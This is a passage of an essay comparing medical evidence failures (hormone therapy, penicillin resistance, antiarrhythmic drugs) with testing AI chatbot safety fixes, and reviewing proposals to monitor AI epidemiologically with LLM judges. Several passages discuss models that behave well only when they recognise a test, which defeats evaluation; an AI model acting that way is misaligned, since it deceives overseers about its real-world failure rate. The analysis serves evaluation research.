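Confounding probably explains part of the gap, because women who took hormones tended to be richer and healthier already. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* mentions an analysis that came close to the trial results after adjusting for socioeconomic status. The choice of comparison also mattered, because if hormones cause heart attacks soon after women start taking them, a study of long-standing users will miss many of the women who were harmed. In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008)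 reanalyzed the nurses' data by comparing women who had just started hormones with women who had not. The starters had 1.42 times the other women's rate of heart disease in the first two years and 0.96 times their rate over the whole period. Neither figure is precise, but the large benefit disappeared without any new data. Differences in length of follow-up and in how long after menopause women began treatment could explain most of the remaining gap with the trial.

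Hormone therapy also had a plausible mechanism. In the trial, the pills reduced LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, by 12.7% compared with placebo and raised HDL, which is associated with a healthier heart, by 7.3%, but heart disease still rose. A doctor who had asked for a mechanism before prescribing hormones would have found one and felt reassured.

Doctors may then have applied the trial's result too widely. Its participants were 63 years old on average, and most women who want relief from hot flushes are younger. Buzduga, Bobu and colleagues (2026), in *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, report that the share of American women past the menopause who used hormones fell from about 27% in 1999 to under 5% in 2020. They still advise against hormones for preventing heart disease, but think that starting soon after the menopause may be neutral or mildly beneficial. Results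 for younger women conflict. In a Swedish analysis of 919,614 women aged 50 to 58, those on combined pills had about a 21% higher rate of heart disease. But Swain (2026), in *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk*, describes a long-term study that found no increase in heart attacks, strokes, blood clots or deaths among women aged 45 to 59. American regulators removed their most prominent warning from menopausal hormone products in November 2025.

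### Penicillin and the bacteria that survived it

*Staphylococcus aureus* is a common bacterium that infects wounds and can cause blood poisoning. When doctors began using penicillin in the early 1940s, it killed nearly all strains of the bacterium. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the bacteriologist Mary Barber tested staphylococci from infected patients and found that 14% were resistant to penicillin in 1946, 38% in 1947 and 59% in 1948.

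Penicillin became less effective against staphylococci even though the drug itself had not changed. A few staphylococci had always made penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks penicillin down. When penicillin killed their competitors, these bacteria multiplied and spread from patient to patient. Because the drug worked, doctors used it more widely, which strengthened this selection. A trial in 1943 could have measured penicillin's effect perfectly and still have been a poor guide to treating patients in 1948. The bacteria did not have to detect the drug or plan around it for this to happen. Safety training might similarly favour language models that behave well only when they recognise a test.

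Understanding how resistance worked helped doctors only for a while. Chemists developed methicillin, a form of penicillin that penicillinase could not easily break down, and it reached hospitals in 1959. By the end of 1960, a British laboratory had found staphylococci that resisted it. Penicillins work by blocking the enzymes that build the bacterium's cell wall. The resistant strains had a different defence, an extra wall-building enzyme that these drugs could not easily block. Genetic evidence suggests that some staphylococci had acquired this enzyme in the 1940s, before methicillin existed.

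In the late 1950s Barber and her colleagues had some success with a cruder approach. They restricted penicillin at Hammersmith and gave other antibiotics in pairs, so that a bacterium had to resist both drugs to survive. The share of resistant infections fell. This population-level measure required an understanding of selection but very little knowledge of the biochemistry.

### Heart drugs and the surrogate that improved

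A heart attack can leave damaged muscle that sets off extra heartbeats. Patients with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly from a collapse of the heart's rhythm. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to prevent sudden deaths and prescribed them widely. As with the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts, the reasoning was sensible, but nobody had tested whether following it reduced deaths.

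The number of extra beats was a *surrogate outcome*, an easily measured stand-in for the harm that matters. A portable recorder can show within a day whether a drug has reduced the extra beats. A trial that counts deaths needs far more patients and must follow them for months or years.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, counted deaths. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes a design that favored the drugs. The investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 people who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra heartbeats. They then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats subsided to take either the drug or a placebo. Everyone in the drug group had therefore already responded well by the measure doctors were using.

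After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Abnormal heart rhythms killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group, so the drugs had increased the kind of death doctors hoped they would prevent. The investigators could not explain why. The drugs may have caused dangerous rhythms by slowing the electrical signals in damaged heart muscle.

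A surrogate such as extra heartbeats can mislead in two ways. The extra beats may be only a sign of a badly damaged heart, in which case removing them does not help the patient. Or they may cause some deaths, while the drug that suppresses them causes more deaths by another route. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, argues that reasoning from mechanisms is reliable only when someone has identified all the relevant ones and knows how they behave under treatment. He thinks this is sometimes possible. A large goitre can press on the windpipe, and radiotherapy shrinks goitres safely, so doctors could infer that radiotherapy would help these patients breathe, and a trial later confirmed it. The inference about heart drugs was much riskier because a drug that alters the heart's electrical signals affects far more than the extra beats.

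Howick repeats an estimate that drugs of this type killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. Nobody counted those deaths directly, so the figure is very rough. Doctors may also have avoided flecainide too broadly since then. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, notes that the trial included only people whose heart attack was between six days and two years earlier, and that doctors have since withheld the drug from patients with quite different heart conditions.

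Trust in a wrong mechanism, the miasma theory that bad smells cause disease, also led London to flush its cesspools into the Thames. Cholera killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848 and 1849, and the extra sewage in the drinking water probably contributed, though nobody can say by how much. In the 1860s, engineers who mostly still believed the theory built sewers that discharged further downstream, which helped to end cholera in the city.

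### What people could have noticed

In most of these cases, some evidence of the problem existed well before doctors changed their practice. In 1980, British researchers gave lorcainide, another drug for irregular heartbeats, to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* recounts that by the sixth week nine patients on the drug had died, compared with one on placebo. Among the survivors who still had recordings, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The surrogate had improved while deaths rose, seven years before the larger trial began. The researchers concluded that lorcainide worked against arrhythmia, and they did not publish their results until 1993. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* adds that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new arrhythmias, especially in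 people with heart disease.

Many heart specialists also had doubts. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's history of the case. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory that extra beats lead to sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. American regulators and drug companies then held a conference to decide what evidence new drugs would need. The cardiologist who led it had the companies' support and prevented critics from debating the theory, and the regulators accepted the suppression of extra beats as sufficient evidence. Holman concludes that the case does not show that statistics are better than mechanisms, because the experts never agreed on the mechanism and commercial pressure made it look settled. This fairly corrects Howick's simpler account. Still, it took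 a trial that counted deaths to show that the doubters were right, and even they may not have expected the drugs to more than double the death rate.

The clearest early warning about hormone therapy came from deaths unrelated to heart disease. Petitti, Perlman and Sidney (1987) compared 2,656 women who had used oestrogen with 3,437 who had not, and found that the users were also less likely to die from accidents, suicide or homicide. Oestrogen does not prevent homicide, so the two groups must have differed in other ways, which could also explain the users' better heart health. In 1997 *Impact of postmenopausal hormone therapy on cardiovascular events and cancer* warned that prescribing depended on inadequate evidence and marketing. A year later, a randomised trial of 2,763 women who already had heart disease found no overall benefit from hormone therapy and about 50% more heart attacks and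 coronary deaths in the first year. Some researchers suggested that this early danger applied only to women who were already ill.

Ernst Chain and Edward Abraham described penicillinase, a bacterial enzyme that destroys penicillin, in 1940, before the drug had cured anyone of a blood infection. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that doses too small to kill bacteria would make them resistant. The best evidence on scurvy came from an Arctic expedition in the 1890s. The men who lived ashore on fresh bear meat stayed healthy, while the ship's crew, who had lime juice but little fresh meat, fell ill. Observers correctly concluded that the lime juice was not protecting anyone, but they mistakenly blamed tinned food for the disease.

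These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were, since doctors can find a few odd results against almost any treatment that works. Still, the failures show that no single rule about mechanisms would have prevented them all. Ignorance of the mechanism did the most damage with scurvy, because the navy could not tell a trivial change from a disastrous one. With the heart drugs and the cesspools, the most damage came from trusting a mechanism, and such trust also made the weak evidence for hormones look stronger.

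These errors called for different precautions. One good trial that counted heart attacks or deaths was enough to reveal the failure of the hormones, and another did the same for the heart drugs. Neither trial depended on a new discovery in biology. Lind's trial of lemons and the early tests of penicillin gave correct results, but the remedies failed years later, after the navy switched to a different fruit and the use of penicillin led to resistant bacteria. To catch that kind of failure, someone has to keep measuring the harm in conditions where the remedy is really needed, or know enough about how it works to see which changes will matter.

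## What can be inferred without knowing the mechanism

Suppose a developer adds an instruction to a chatbot, and the rate of delusional replies falls in tests. The developer wants to conclude that the instruction caused the fall and that it will protect future users. Philosophers of medicine have argued for two decades about how much one must know about mechanisms to draw such conclusions. Most now accept that a good enough experiment can identify a cause without showing how it works. Predicting what will happen outside the experiment is harder, and knowing the mechanism helps more with that.

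### The Russo–Williamson thesis

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that causal claims in medicine rest on two kinds of evidence. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, gives a more exact version of what philosophers call the Russo–Williamson thesis. To establish that *A* causes *B*, one normally has to establish that *A* and *B* are correlated, and that some mechanism links them and can account for the correlation. "Correlated" means that the probability of *B* still depends on *A* after researchers have allowed for *C*, the potential confounders:

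P(*B* | *A*, *C*) ≠ P(*B* | *C*)

To "establish" a claim is to be confident enough to use it as evidence for other claims, without expecting later findings to overturn it.

The argument for the thesis starts from the many ways a correlation can mislead. Coeliac disease and HIV both became more common over the same years, though neither causes the other. Researchers who measure enough outcomes will also find some correlations by chance. When the International Agency for Research on Cancer reviewed mobile phones, two large studies had linked the heaviest use to certain cancers. The agency found only weak evidence of a mechanism, thought chance or bias was the most likely explanation, and did not treat phones as an established cause. In 2002 it judged the human evidence on aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, too limited. Some years later the agency accepted that the acid causes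 cancer, because laboratory evidence of the mechanism had become strong, even though there was little new human evidence.

This puts Williamson at odds with evidence-based medicine, a movement that ranks evidence by type, usually with randomised trials near the top and reasoning about mechanisms at the bottom. His best example against the ranking is a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborn babies whose lungs are too immature to do it. Early studies without randomisation suggested that the machine raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood well why it should. Researchers still ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the comparison groups died. Williamson thinks the trials were arguably unnecessary. The heart drugs that killed patients also had a plausible mechanism, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in survival among patients who took them.

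### Mechanisms as a goal and as a method

In *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, Broadbent (2011) contrasts two attitudes. The *mechanistic stance* is that researchers may infer a cause if and only if they have identified the mechanism behind it. The *black-box stance*, which he associates with Doll and Peto's work on cancer, is that they may infer causes from comparisons between groups and leave the mechanism for later. Broadbent doubts that any working epidemiologist holds either view in pure form.

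Broadbent thinks mechanisms are worth finding, because someone who knows how paracetamol relieves pain can say when it will work and may be able to predict some of its other effects. He calls the search for mechanisms "a good goal, but a lousy method" for deciding what to believe. People who cannot imagine how something works tend to conclude that it doesn't, so requiring a mechanism favours the ones they already believe in, as it did when doctors believed in miasma. Snow and Semmelweis both had the details of the mechanism wrong, and we still think their evidence was good, so its quality cannot have depended on getting the mechanism right. Broadbent's everyday example is raki, a clear Turkish spirit that goes cloudy when someone adds water. Turks knew for centuries that the water caused this before anyone could explain it.

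If researchers had to know the mechanism behind a cause before believing in it, they could also never justify believing in any cause. A mechanism consists of smaller causes and effects, and each of those would need a mechanism of its own. Researchers would either reach a step with no further mechanism, which would break the rule, or go on forever without satisfying it.

Even a correct account of a mechanism can draw attention to the wrong place. Doctors knew in detail how acid damages the stomach lining and causes ulcers, but this did not lead them to *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium responsible for the excess acid in many patients. The discovery began with a chance observation, and many doctors were sceptical because they thought bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Interpretability researchers could similarly trace, correctly, how a model composes a flattering reply and miss that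 the easiest thing to change is the feedback that rewarded flattery in training.

### Knowing that a mechanism exists

Howick argues against the Russo–Williamson thesis by citing treatments that doctors accepted on comparative studies alone. They used aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They still don't fully understand how general anaesthesia works, or why electrical stimulation deep in the brain suppresses the tremors of Parkinson's disease. He adds that a proposed mechanism doesn't make up for poor comparisons. Doctors who bled their patients had a theory of why it worked and had also watched patients recover afterwards, so they needed better evidence rather than another kind.

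Howick accepts reasoning from mechanisms when researchers know every relevant link, as with the goitre that presses on the windpipe. He also requires them to allow for biological mechanisms being complex and producing their effects only some of the time. Few cases meet both conditions. He cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat.

Williamson replies that these examples concern the details of mechanisms, whereas the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists. Suppose that several large, well-run trials agree that aspirin relieves pain, that the effect is too large for chance or bias to explain, and that nothing else known about the body rules it out. Causation is then the only explanation left, so some mechanism in the body must produce the relief. The trials therefore provide both kinds of evidence. Williamson (2025) argues in *Is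 causal inference just statistical inference?* that randomisation indirectly confirms that a mechanism exists, because it makes hidden confounding less likely.

Howick had already heard this reply from Williamson in correspondence, and he suspected it was circular. If a trial's result is the evidence that a mechanism exists, then requiring a mechanism seems to add nothing to the trial. Williamson answers that the requirement matters when other knowledge counts against any mechanism. His example is a trial, published as a provocation, of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. In 2000, researchers had someone pray for a randomly chosen group of them, years after they had recovered or died. That group turned out to have had shorter fevers and shorter hospital stays. Williamson thinks no trial could establish that the prayer caused this, because a mechanism that works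 backwards in time would conflict with established science.

Howick would reject the trial on its own evidence. It found no significant difference in deaths, it may have picked out favourable results from many outcomes, and the typical length of stay differed by only a day. These objections are sound in this case, but people look much harder for flaws in a result they already find hard to believe, so beliefs about mechanisms probably influence even Howick's approach.

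### What the two sides still dispute

Much of the disagreement disappears if "a mechanism" means "some mechanism or other". Broadbent attacked the demand to *identify* a mechanism, and he reads "smoking causes lung cancer" as a claim that some mechanism connects the two. But his objection still counts against the original 2007 argument. Russo and Williamson supported their thesis with the case of Semmelweis, whose results were rejected until germ theory explained them. If repeated trials can show that a mechanism exists, Semmelweis's colleagues could have repeated his experiment instead of waiting for germ theory.

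The main remaining dispute is how often comparisons are enough by themselves. Williamson says they very rarely meet all his conditions in practice, while Howick thinks good trials often settle the matter. Fiorentino and Dammann, writing as epidemiologists in *Evidence, Illness, and Causation*, hold that the two kinds of evidence are often sufficient together, but not both necessary. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) defend the stricter view under a new name, Evidential Pluralism, in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* They argue that mechanistic studies and group comparisons tend to be biased in different ways, so checking both makes errors less likely. Critics point to aducanumab, a drug that American regulators approved largely on mechanistic evidence and whose maker later abandoned it.

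Wilde (2025), in *Evidential Pluralism and accounts of establishing*, raises a technical objection about the word "establish", arguing that the thesis should not assume people can establish something false. This matters less for deciding what to do, because Williamson separates establishing a cause from acting on one. He thinks it can be right to act before the evidence is conclusive when a precaution takes little money or effort, or when doing nothing could do great harm.

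AI developers are well placed to get evidence that both sides could accept. They can run the same model on thousands of conversations, adding a new instruction to a random selection of them and keeping everything else the same. If the rate of harmful replies is much lower with the instruction, and others replicate the result, the developers know that the instruction caused the reduction in those conversations.

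### Moving from the test to the world

Extrapolation is inferring that an effect found in one population or setting will hold in another. *Randomised trials in context* summarises the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's view that a successful trial shows only that the treatment helped some of the people in it. The claim that it will help other people needs separate evidence.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, give the example of benoxaprofen, a drug that worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed a number of elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and the livers of frail old people work less well, so doctors should have suspected a danger even without knowing how the drug produced its benefits.

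In another of their examples, a forecaster needed to know who controlled a family's food but did not need to know how children digest it. A programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave mothers and young children extra food, health care and nutrition advice, and severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar programme in Bangladesh achieved little or nothing. Families there often used the extra food to replace part of what they already ate. The programme also advised mothers, although men did the shopping and mothers-in-law ran many of the households.

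Williamson argues that extrapolating from one population to another requires evidence that the mechanisms in the two are similar, including any that might cancel the effect. D-limonene, a compound in citrus peel, causes cancer in male rats, but through a protein that only male rats have. The International Agency for Research on Cancer therefore did not conclude that it causes cancer in people. The agency had no human studies of benzo[a]pyrene either, but it concluded that the chemical causes cancer in humans because the mechanism in animals closely matched what researchers knew of human biology.

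This approach faces a puzzle that the philosopher Daniel Steel named the "extrapolator's circle". To know that rats resemble people in the relevant ways, researchers seem to need to know already what the chemical does to people, which would make the rat study unnecessary. Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of the chemical's action at which the two species are most likely to differ. For example, mice neutralise aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds, at a stage where rats and humans do not, so rats were the better guide to its effects on people.

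Howick and colleagues seem to overstate their objection that the human studies used in this comparison make the rat studies redundant. By their own account, the human evidence on the crucial stage came from blood samples. Blood samples cannot show whether anyone gets cancer, so that evidence came from the rat studies.

Their other warnings are more convincing. Researchers usually study mechanisms in artificial conditions, so their findings need extrapolating too. In the laboratory, St John's wort stimulates enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids, but the steroid levels researchers measured in people who took it did not fall. Howick and colleagues conclude that knowledge of mechanisms is most useful as a warning against applying a result too widely. Dragulinescu, who once criticised the Russo–Williamson thesis, now disagrees with Howick and accepts that combining knowledge of mechanisms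 with population studies makes extrapolation safer than using either alone.

Nobody in this debate says that extrapolation always requires knowing the complete mechanism. Williamson quotes the philosopher Francesco Guala, whose example is auctions of oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Guala argues that large parts of a mechanism can remain unknown if there are good reasons to think they are the same in the laboratory and outside it.

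### A fix that works less well in use

Suppose a fix for a chatbot cuts harm by 80% in short conversations and by 20% in long ones, and that without the fix, one conversation in ten causes harm, whatever its length. The developer tests 1,000 conversations, 900 of them short. Without the fix, 90 short conversations and 10 long ones would cause harm. With it, 18 short ones and 8 long ones do. The test therefore shows a 74% reduction in harm, from 100 cases to 26.

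In real use, six-tenths of conversations are long. Of every 1,000, 40 short ones and 60 long ones would go wrong without the fix, and 8 and 48 go wrong with it. Harm falls from 100 cases to 56, a cut of only 44%. The test was accurate and the fix has not changed, but more than twice as much harm remains as the developer expected. If *s* is the share of the original harm that occurs in short conversations, the calculation is

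overall cut = 80% × *s* + 20% × (1 − *s*)

and *s* was 0.9 in the test and 0.4 in use.

The formula uses shares of harm, which equal shares of conversations only if long and short conversations are equally risky, and they may well not be. If long conversations went wrong twice as often as short ones, the fix would score 69% in the test and 35% in use.

To foresee the drop, the developer has to know how well the fix works at each conversation length and how much of the harm in actual use occurs in long conversations. Sorting the test results by length shows the first, and the company's usage records can show the second. The developer doesn't need to know what the model computes, or even why length matters.

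The developer does have to think of conversation length, however. Conversations also differ in language, topic, the user's age and many other ways, and no test can sort its results by all of them. A rough idea of how the harm comes about helps the developer choose, as it helped Snow. That idea can be about behaviour. Perhaps an instruction at the start of a conversation loses its influence as more text follows it, or perhaps people who talk to a chatbot for hours are more unwell to begin with. Repeating the instruction every twenty messages should help in the first case but may do little in the second. In the *DelusionEval* experiment, models did worse when they received more of the same users' earlier messages, so the longer record itself must have made some difference.

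Sorting by length works only because the test included some long conversations. If a company lets its chatbot send emails for the first time, the old tests contain no such cases. The developer can run new tests, or argue that whatever made the fix work before will also make it work when the chatbot sends emails. Knowledge of the model's internals could support that argument if it showed that the same process operates in both settings.

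### The limit on rare failures

Some harms are too rare to appear in a test at all. Suppose a model fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, and a developer runs *n* independent tests. The chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A model that fails at that rate would still pass all 3,000 tests about one time in twenty, and it would fail about a million times in a billion conversations.

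The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. To lower the bound to 1,000 failures in a billion conversations, the developer would need three million tests without a failure. Remedies for rare failures are also hard to test. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a developer who wants a good chance of detecting that a fix has halved the rate needs to test nearly half a million conversations with the fix and as many without it. Developers can find failures faster by deliberately choosing difficult conversations, but the results don't give the rate in ordinary use unless the developers also know how often such conversations occur.

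The calculation assumes the tests are independent. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 30 scenarios, each in 100 slightly different wordings. If the model handles every wording of a scenario the same way, the developer has in effect run 30 tests, and the bound rises to about 1 in 10.

The tests must also resemble real use. If nine-tenths of the 3,000 tests are short conversations, only 300 are long, and the bound on the failure rate for long conversations is 1 in 100. If 600 million of every billion real conversations are long, finding no failures in the tests would still be compatible with six million failures in long conversations.

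A model that can tell tests from real use is a more serious problem. Suppose it fails in one real conversation in 100 but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, it will pass them all, however many there are, and the results will put no limit on how often it fails in real use. If it recognises nine in ten of 3,000 tests, only the other 300 are informative, and the developer may not know which ones they are. Training could favour this pattern even if the model is not trying to deceive anyone. Researchers have measured how often models recognise tests, but that rate alone does not show what a model would do when it takes a situation to be real.

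Reweighting cannot correct for this, because the developer has no results from conversations the model took to be real. The developer would have to make tests the model cannot distinguish from use, find evidence inside the model of what it would do, or watch it in actual use. Howick and colleagues suggest something like the last option for medicine. When doctors lack knowledge of mechanisms, they could introduce a treatment slowly and modify it according to what they systematically observe.

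Releasing a chatbot in a random 1% of its billion conversations would provide ten million real cases. If none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in ten million, or 300 failures in the full billion. This holds only if someone would notice every failure, and an abusive reply is much easier to notice than a subtle error in software. Any failures would also affect real people, so a gradual release is a poor way to learn about a harm that is unacceptable even once.

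## Proposals to monitor AI as epidemiologists monitor disease

During a gradual release, a developer can learn only about failures that somebody notices and records. Health services have long kept such records of disease. Doctors report cases of measles, registrars note causes of death, and epidemiologists look for groups with unusually high rates of disease or death. Two recent proposals would do something similar for AI. One would have banks, hospitals and law firms record the output their staff get from a model and what the staff do with it. The other would follow the health of people who use AI and of people who don't.

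### Recording what experts do with a model's answers

*AI Epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) argues that institutions can identify a model's unreliable answers without looking inside the model, and cites Snow's work on cholera and the studies of smoking as precedents. The proposed system needs only text, so a bank could use it on a model whose weights the vendor keeps secret, and continue using it after switching vendors.

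Each time an expert consults a model, the system fills in eight fields. Suppose a loan officer asks a model to assess a mortgage application from someone with a credit score of 550. That request is the *mission*. The model recommends rejection (the *conclusion*) on the grounds that the score is below the bank's threshold (the *justification*). The justification may not be the real cause of the model's answer, but the system only requires claims that someone can check.

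A second language model, the judge, then reads the exchange alongside the bank's rules and gives three scores of high, medium or low. The *risk level* is how much harm a wrong answer could do. It might be medium here, since the applicant could appeal or apply elsewhere. *Policy alignment* is how well the conclusion fits the rules. It might also be medium if the rules call for a second look at anyone with a large deposit and this applicant has one. *Evidential alignment* is how well the evidence supports the first model's factual claims. It should be high, because 550 is below the threshold.

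Because one of the two alignment scores is below "high", the screen prompts the officer to review the answer. If she sends the application to a senior underwriter, the *override* field changes to "yes" and the *corrective option* field records her decision.

One such record might help with one loan, but the bank could learn from thousands of them that the model's answers about former bankrupts are often poorly supported, or that officers keep replacing one kind of recommendation with another. Tempest-Walters contrasts this with ordinary monitoring software, which might show that a model got 91% of 10,000 loan decisions right without identifying what the other 9% had in common.

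### How the claims changed

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, was more ambitious than the one the journal *AI & Society* accepted in July 2026. It had a single alignment score and an accuracy score, and it claimed that these and the risk level would predict failures much as cholesterol and blood pressure predict heart attacks. An answer counted as a failure if an expert overrode it, or accepted it and the result was bad. In one imagined example, a loan officer sees a warning that the model's answer resembles 500 earlier ones that experts overrode, and that accepting such answers led to 20% more defaults.

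Overrides are a poor test of a score that the expert can see. Suppose the judge assigns its scores at random and flags 100 of 200 answers. Officers look harder at the flagged answers and override 30 of them, but only 10 of the others. The flag then seems to predict overrides, although it contains no information about the answers. In the accepted version, Tempest-Walters recognises this problem and plans to test the scores against later outcomes, such as whether the borrower defaulted.

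The accepted version also presents the claims about whole populations as future work, in three stages. Researchers would first test whether judges score consistently in real institutions, then whether human raters would also mark down the answers that receive low scores, and finally whether the scores are associated with real harm. This version is much more defensible, but it no longer offers evidence that the system can predict failures.

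One planned test would use about 500 exchanges each from medicine, lending and law to check whether the short fields leave out anything important. One statistical model would use the mission, conclusion, justification and risk level to predict which exchanges get low alignment scores from the judge, and another would use the full conversation. The researchers would measure how well each model separates low-scoring exchanges from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The short fields would pass if the researchers can rule out that the model using them does worse by 0.05 or more. A pass would mean that the fields keep enough information to reproduce the judge's scores, whether or not those scores are right.

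An alignment score is therefore a surrogate outcome, like the extra heartbeats that encainide and flecainide suppressed. The comparison with cholesterol has a weakness too, since the hormone pills in the Women's Health Initiative lowered LDL cholesterol while heart disease rose. A bank that chose its models by their alignment scores could get excellent scores without reducing its number of bad loans.

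### Repeatable scores in rheumatology

The accepted version includes a small demonstration using data from *Vignette-based comparative analysis of ChatGPT and specialist treatment decisions for rheumatic patients* (2024). For that study, Labinsky, Nagler and colleagues wrote 20 fictional cases and collected treatment plans for each from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a hospital's board of rheumatologists. Tempest-Walters used 19 of the cases and left out one because the guideline for its disease has no single line of treatment to compare a plan with. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 57 plans twice against the European guidelines.

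The two runs gave the same policy score to 84% of the plans and the same evidence score to 81%. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement was good for both policy alignment (0.79) and evidential alignment (0.74), measured with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

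Risk level had the highest raw agreement, 88%, but a kappa of only 0.16. The judge had rated 52 of the 57 plans high-risk on the first run, so two runs that each assigned a few "medium" ratings at random would agree on about 85% of plans. If the second run also contained no "low" ratings, the published figures imply that the judge rated five plans medium on the first run and four on the second, with only one plan rated medium both times. Tempest-Walters attributes the low kappa to the lack of variety in the cases and expects the risk score to be more useful where the stakes differ more. That may be right, but the demonstration gives no reason to think that the judge can tell a medium risk from a high one.

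Even the high kappas show only that the judge repeats its own scores. A judge that called every plan excellent would be perfectly consistent, even if some of the plans were poor. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models and found that two of them, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly but noticeably favoured answers because of whether they came first or second. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no such bias, and in the rheumatology demonstration it scored the plans one at a time, so it was not choosing between a first and a second answer.

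A better check is to compare the judge's scores with specialists' ratings of the same plans. Labinsky and colleagues had asked four rheumatologists to rate the plans without knowing who wrote them. The specialists preferred the board's plan in 110 of 160 choices and thought it followed the guidelines best. The judge also gave the board the highest average for policy alignment, 2.53 out of 3, compared with 2.16 for GPT-4 and 2.00 for GPT-3.5. The judge and the specialists disagreed on evidence. The specialists gave the logic of the board's justifications a median of about 4.4 out of 5, well above either model's, while the judge scored the board's evidence at 1.95, level with GPT-3.5 and below GPT-4.

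The two questions differ because a justification can be logical without citing anything. Tempest-Walters explains that the board wrote tersely and often relied on evidence outside the guideline, while the judge could give credit only for what was in it. This may have affected the ratings in one case, where a patient had signs of an inflammatory disease of the blood vessels and an unusual combination of antibodies. The board pointed out that drug abuse might explain them, which Labinsky and colleagues singled out as an example of its more critical thinking. The judge rated the board's plan "low" for both policy and evidence, and GPT-3.5's plan "high" for both.

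The specialists are also an imperfect standard. They hardly agreed on which plans they preferred, with a kappa of −0.03 for first treatments and 0.24 for second ones. The first kappa is low partly because most of their choices went to the board, which raises the agreement expected by chance, as it did with the risk scores. Tempest-Walters would give future raters the same scoring instructions and documents as the judge, which should help them agree but could also teach them to overlook whatever the documents omit.

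### AI as something people are exposed to

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating AI as an exposure, like diet or air pollution, and studying how it affects people's health. This method would cover uses of AI that no professional checks, such as a person talking to a chatbot about his delusions.

These proposals borrow a distinction from research on pollution. *Personal exposure* is AI that someone chooses to use, such as for medical advice or emotional support. *Ambient exposure* reaches people whether they choose it or not, as when an algorithm selects the posts they see, decides their insurance claim or helps set their place in a hospital queue. Someone who has never used ChatGPT may still have a lot of ambient exposure. Researchers can study personal exposure by following individuals, but they may have to study ambient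 exposure by comparing whole regions or periods, because few people escape it.

Most experiments so far have been short. Researchers ask people to read an AI-written argument, or to write an essay with a biased model, then measure whether their opinions have changed. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying diet by measuring a single meal. An experiment lasting an afternoon can show that a chatbot changes what someone believes that day, but not whether a year of daily use makes depression more likely. By the time a careful study comes out, people are often using a newer model.

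As an example of their alternative, they sketch a study of teenagers aged 13 to 17 who have never been diagnosed with depression. Researchers would use questionnaires and phone logs to record the teenagers' chatbot use for a year, and would count new cases of depression. They would have to adjust for earlier mental health, family income, social media use and friendships. The adjustment might not be enough, because a teenager who is becoming depressed may turn to a chatbot for comfort, in which case the depression would be causing the use. Education could bias the results in the other direction, because better-educated people tend to be healthier and to use AI more. In a survey of 1,163 American adults that the article analyses, 73% of those who had not finished high school rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a degree. AI could therefore look beneficial even if it had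 no effect, as hormone pills looked beneficial among the nurses.

Changes that individual users did not choose would help with this problem. Parikh and colleagues suggest using new laws and changes to a platform's safety filters as *natural experiments*, in which events outside the researchers' control alter some people's exposure. Suppose one company makes its filters stricter and a rival does not, and new cases of depression then fall from 60 to 45 per 10,000 among the first company's users and from 60 to 55 among the rival's. The stricter filters would appear to have prevented 10 cases per 10,000, by the same reasoning used to compare changes in the districts served by London's water companies. This estimate assumes that new cases would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. It would be wrong if the unhappiest users left the stricter chatbot for its rival, which they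 might do because switching chatbots is far easier than changing water suppliers.

Parikh and colleagues think moderate use of AI might improve someone's health, while heavy use might damage it and a lack of access could also be harmful. They therefore don't see AI simply as a pollutant. Their article is a research agenda and reports no findings on how AI affects health.

### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

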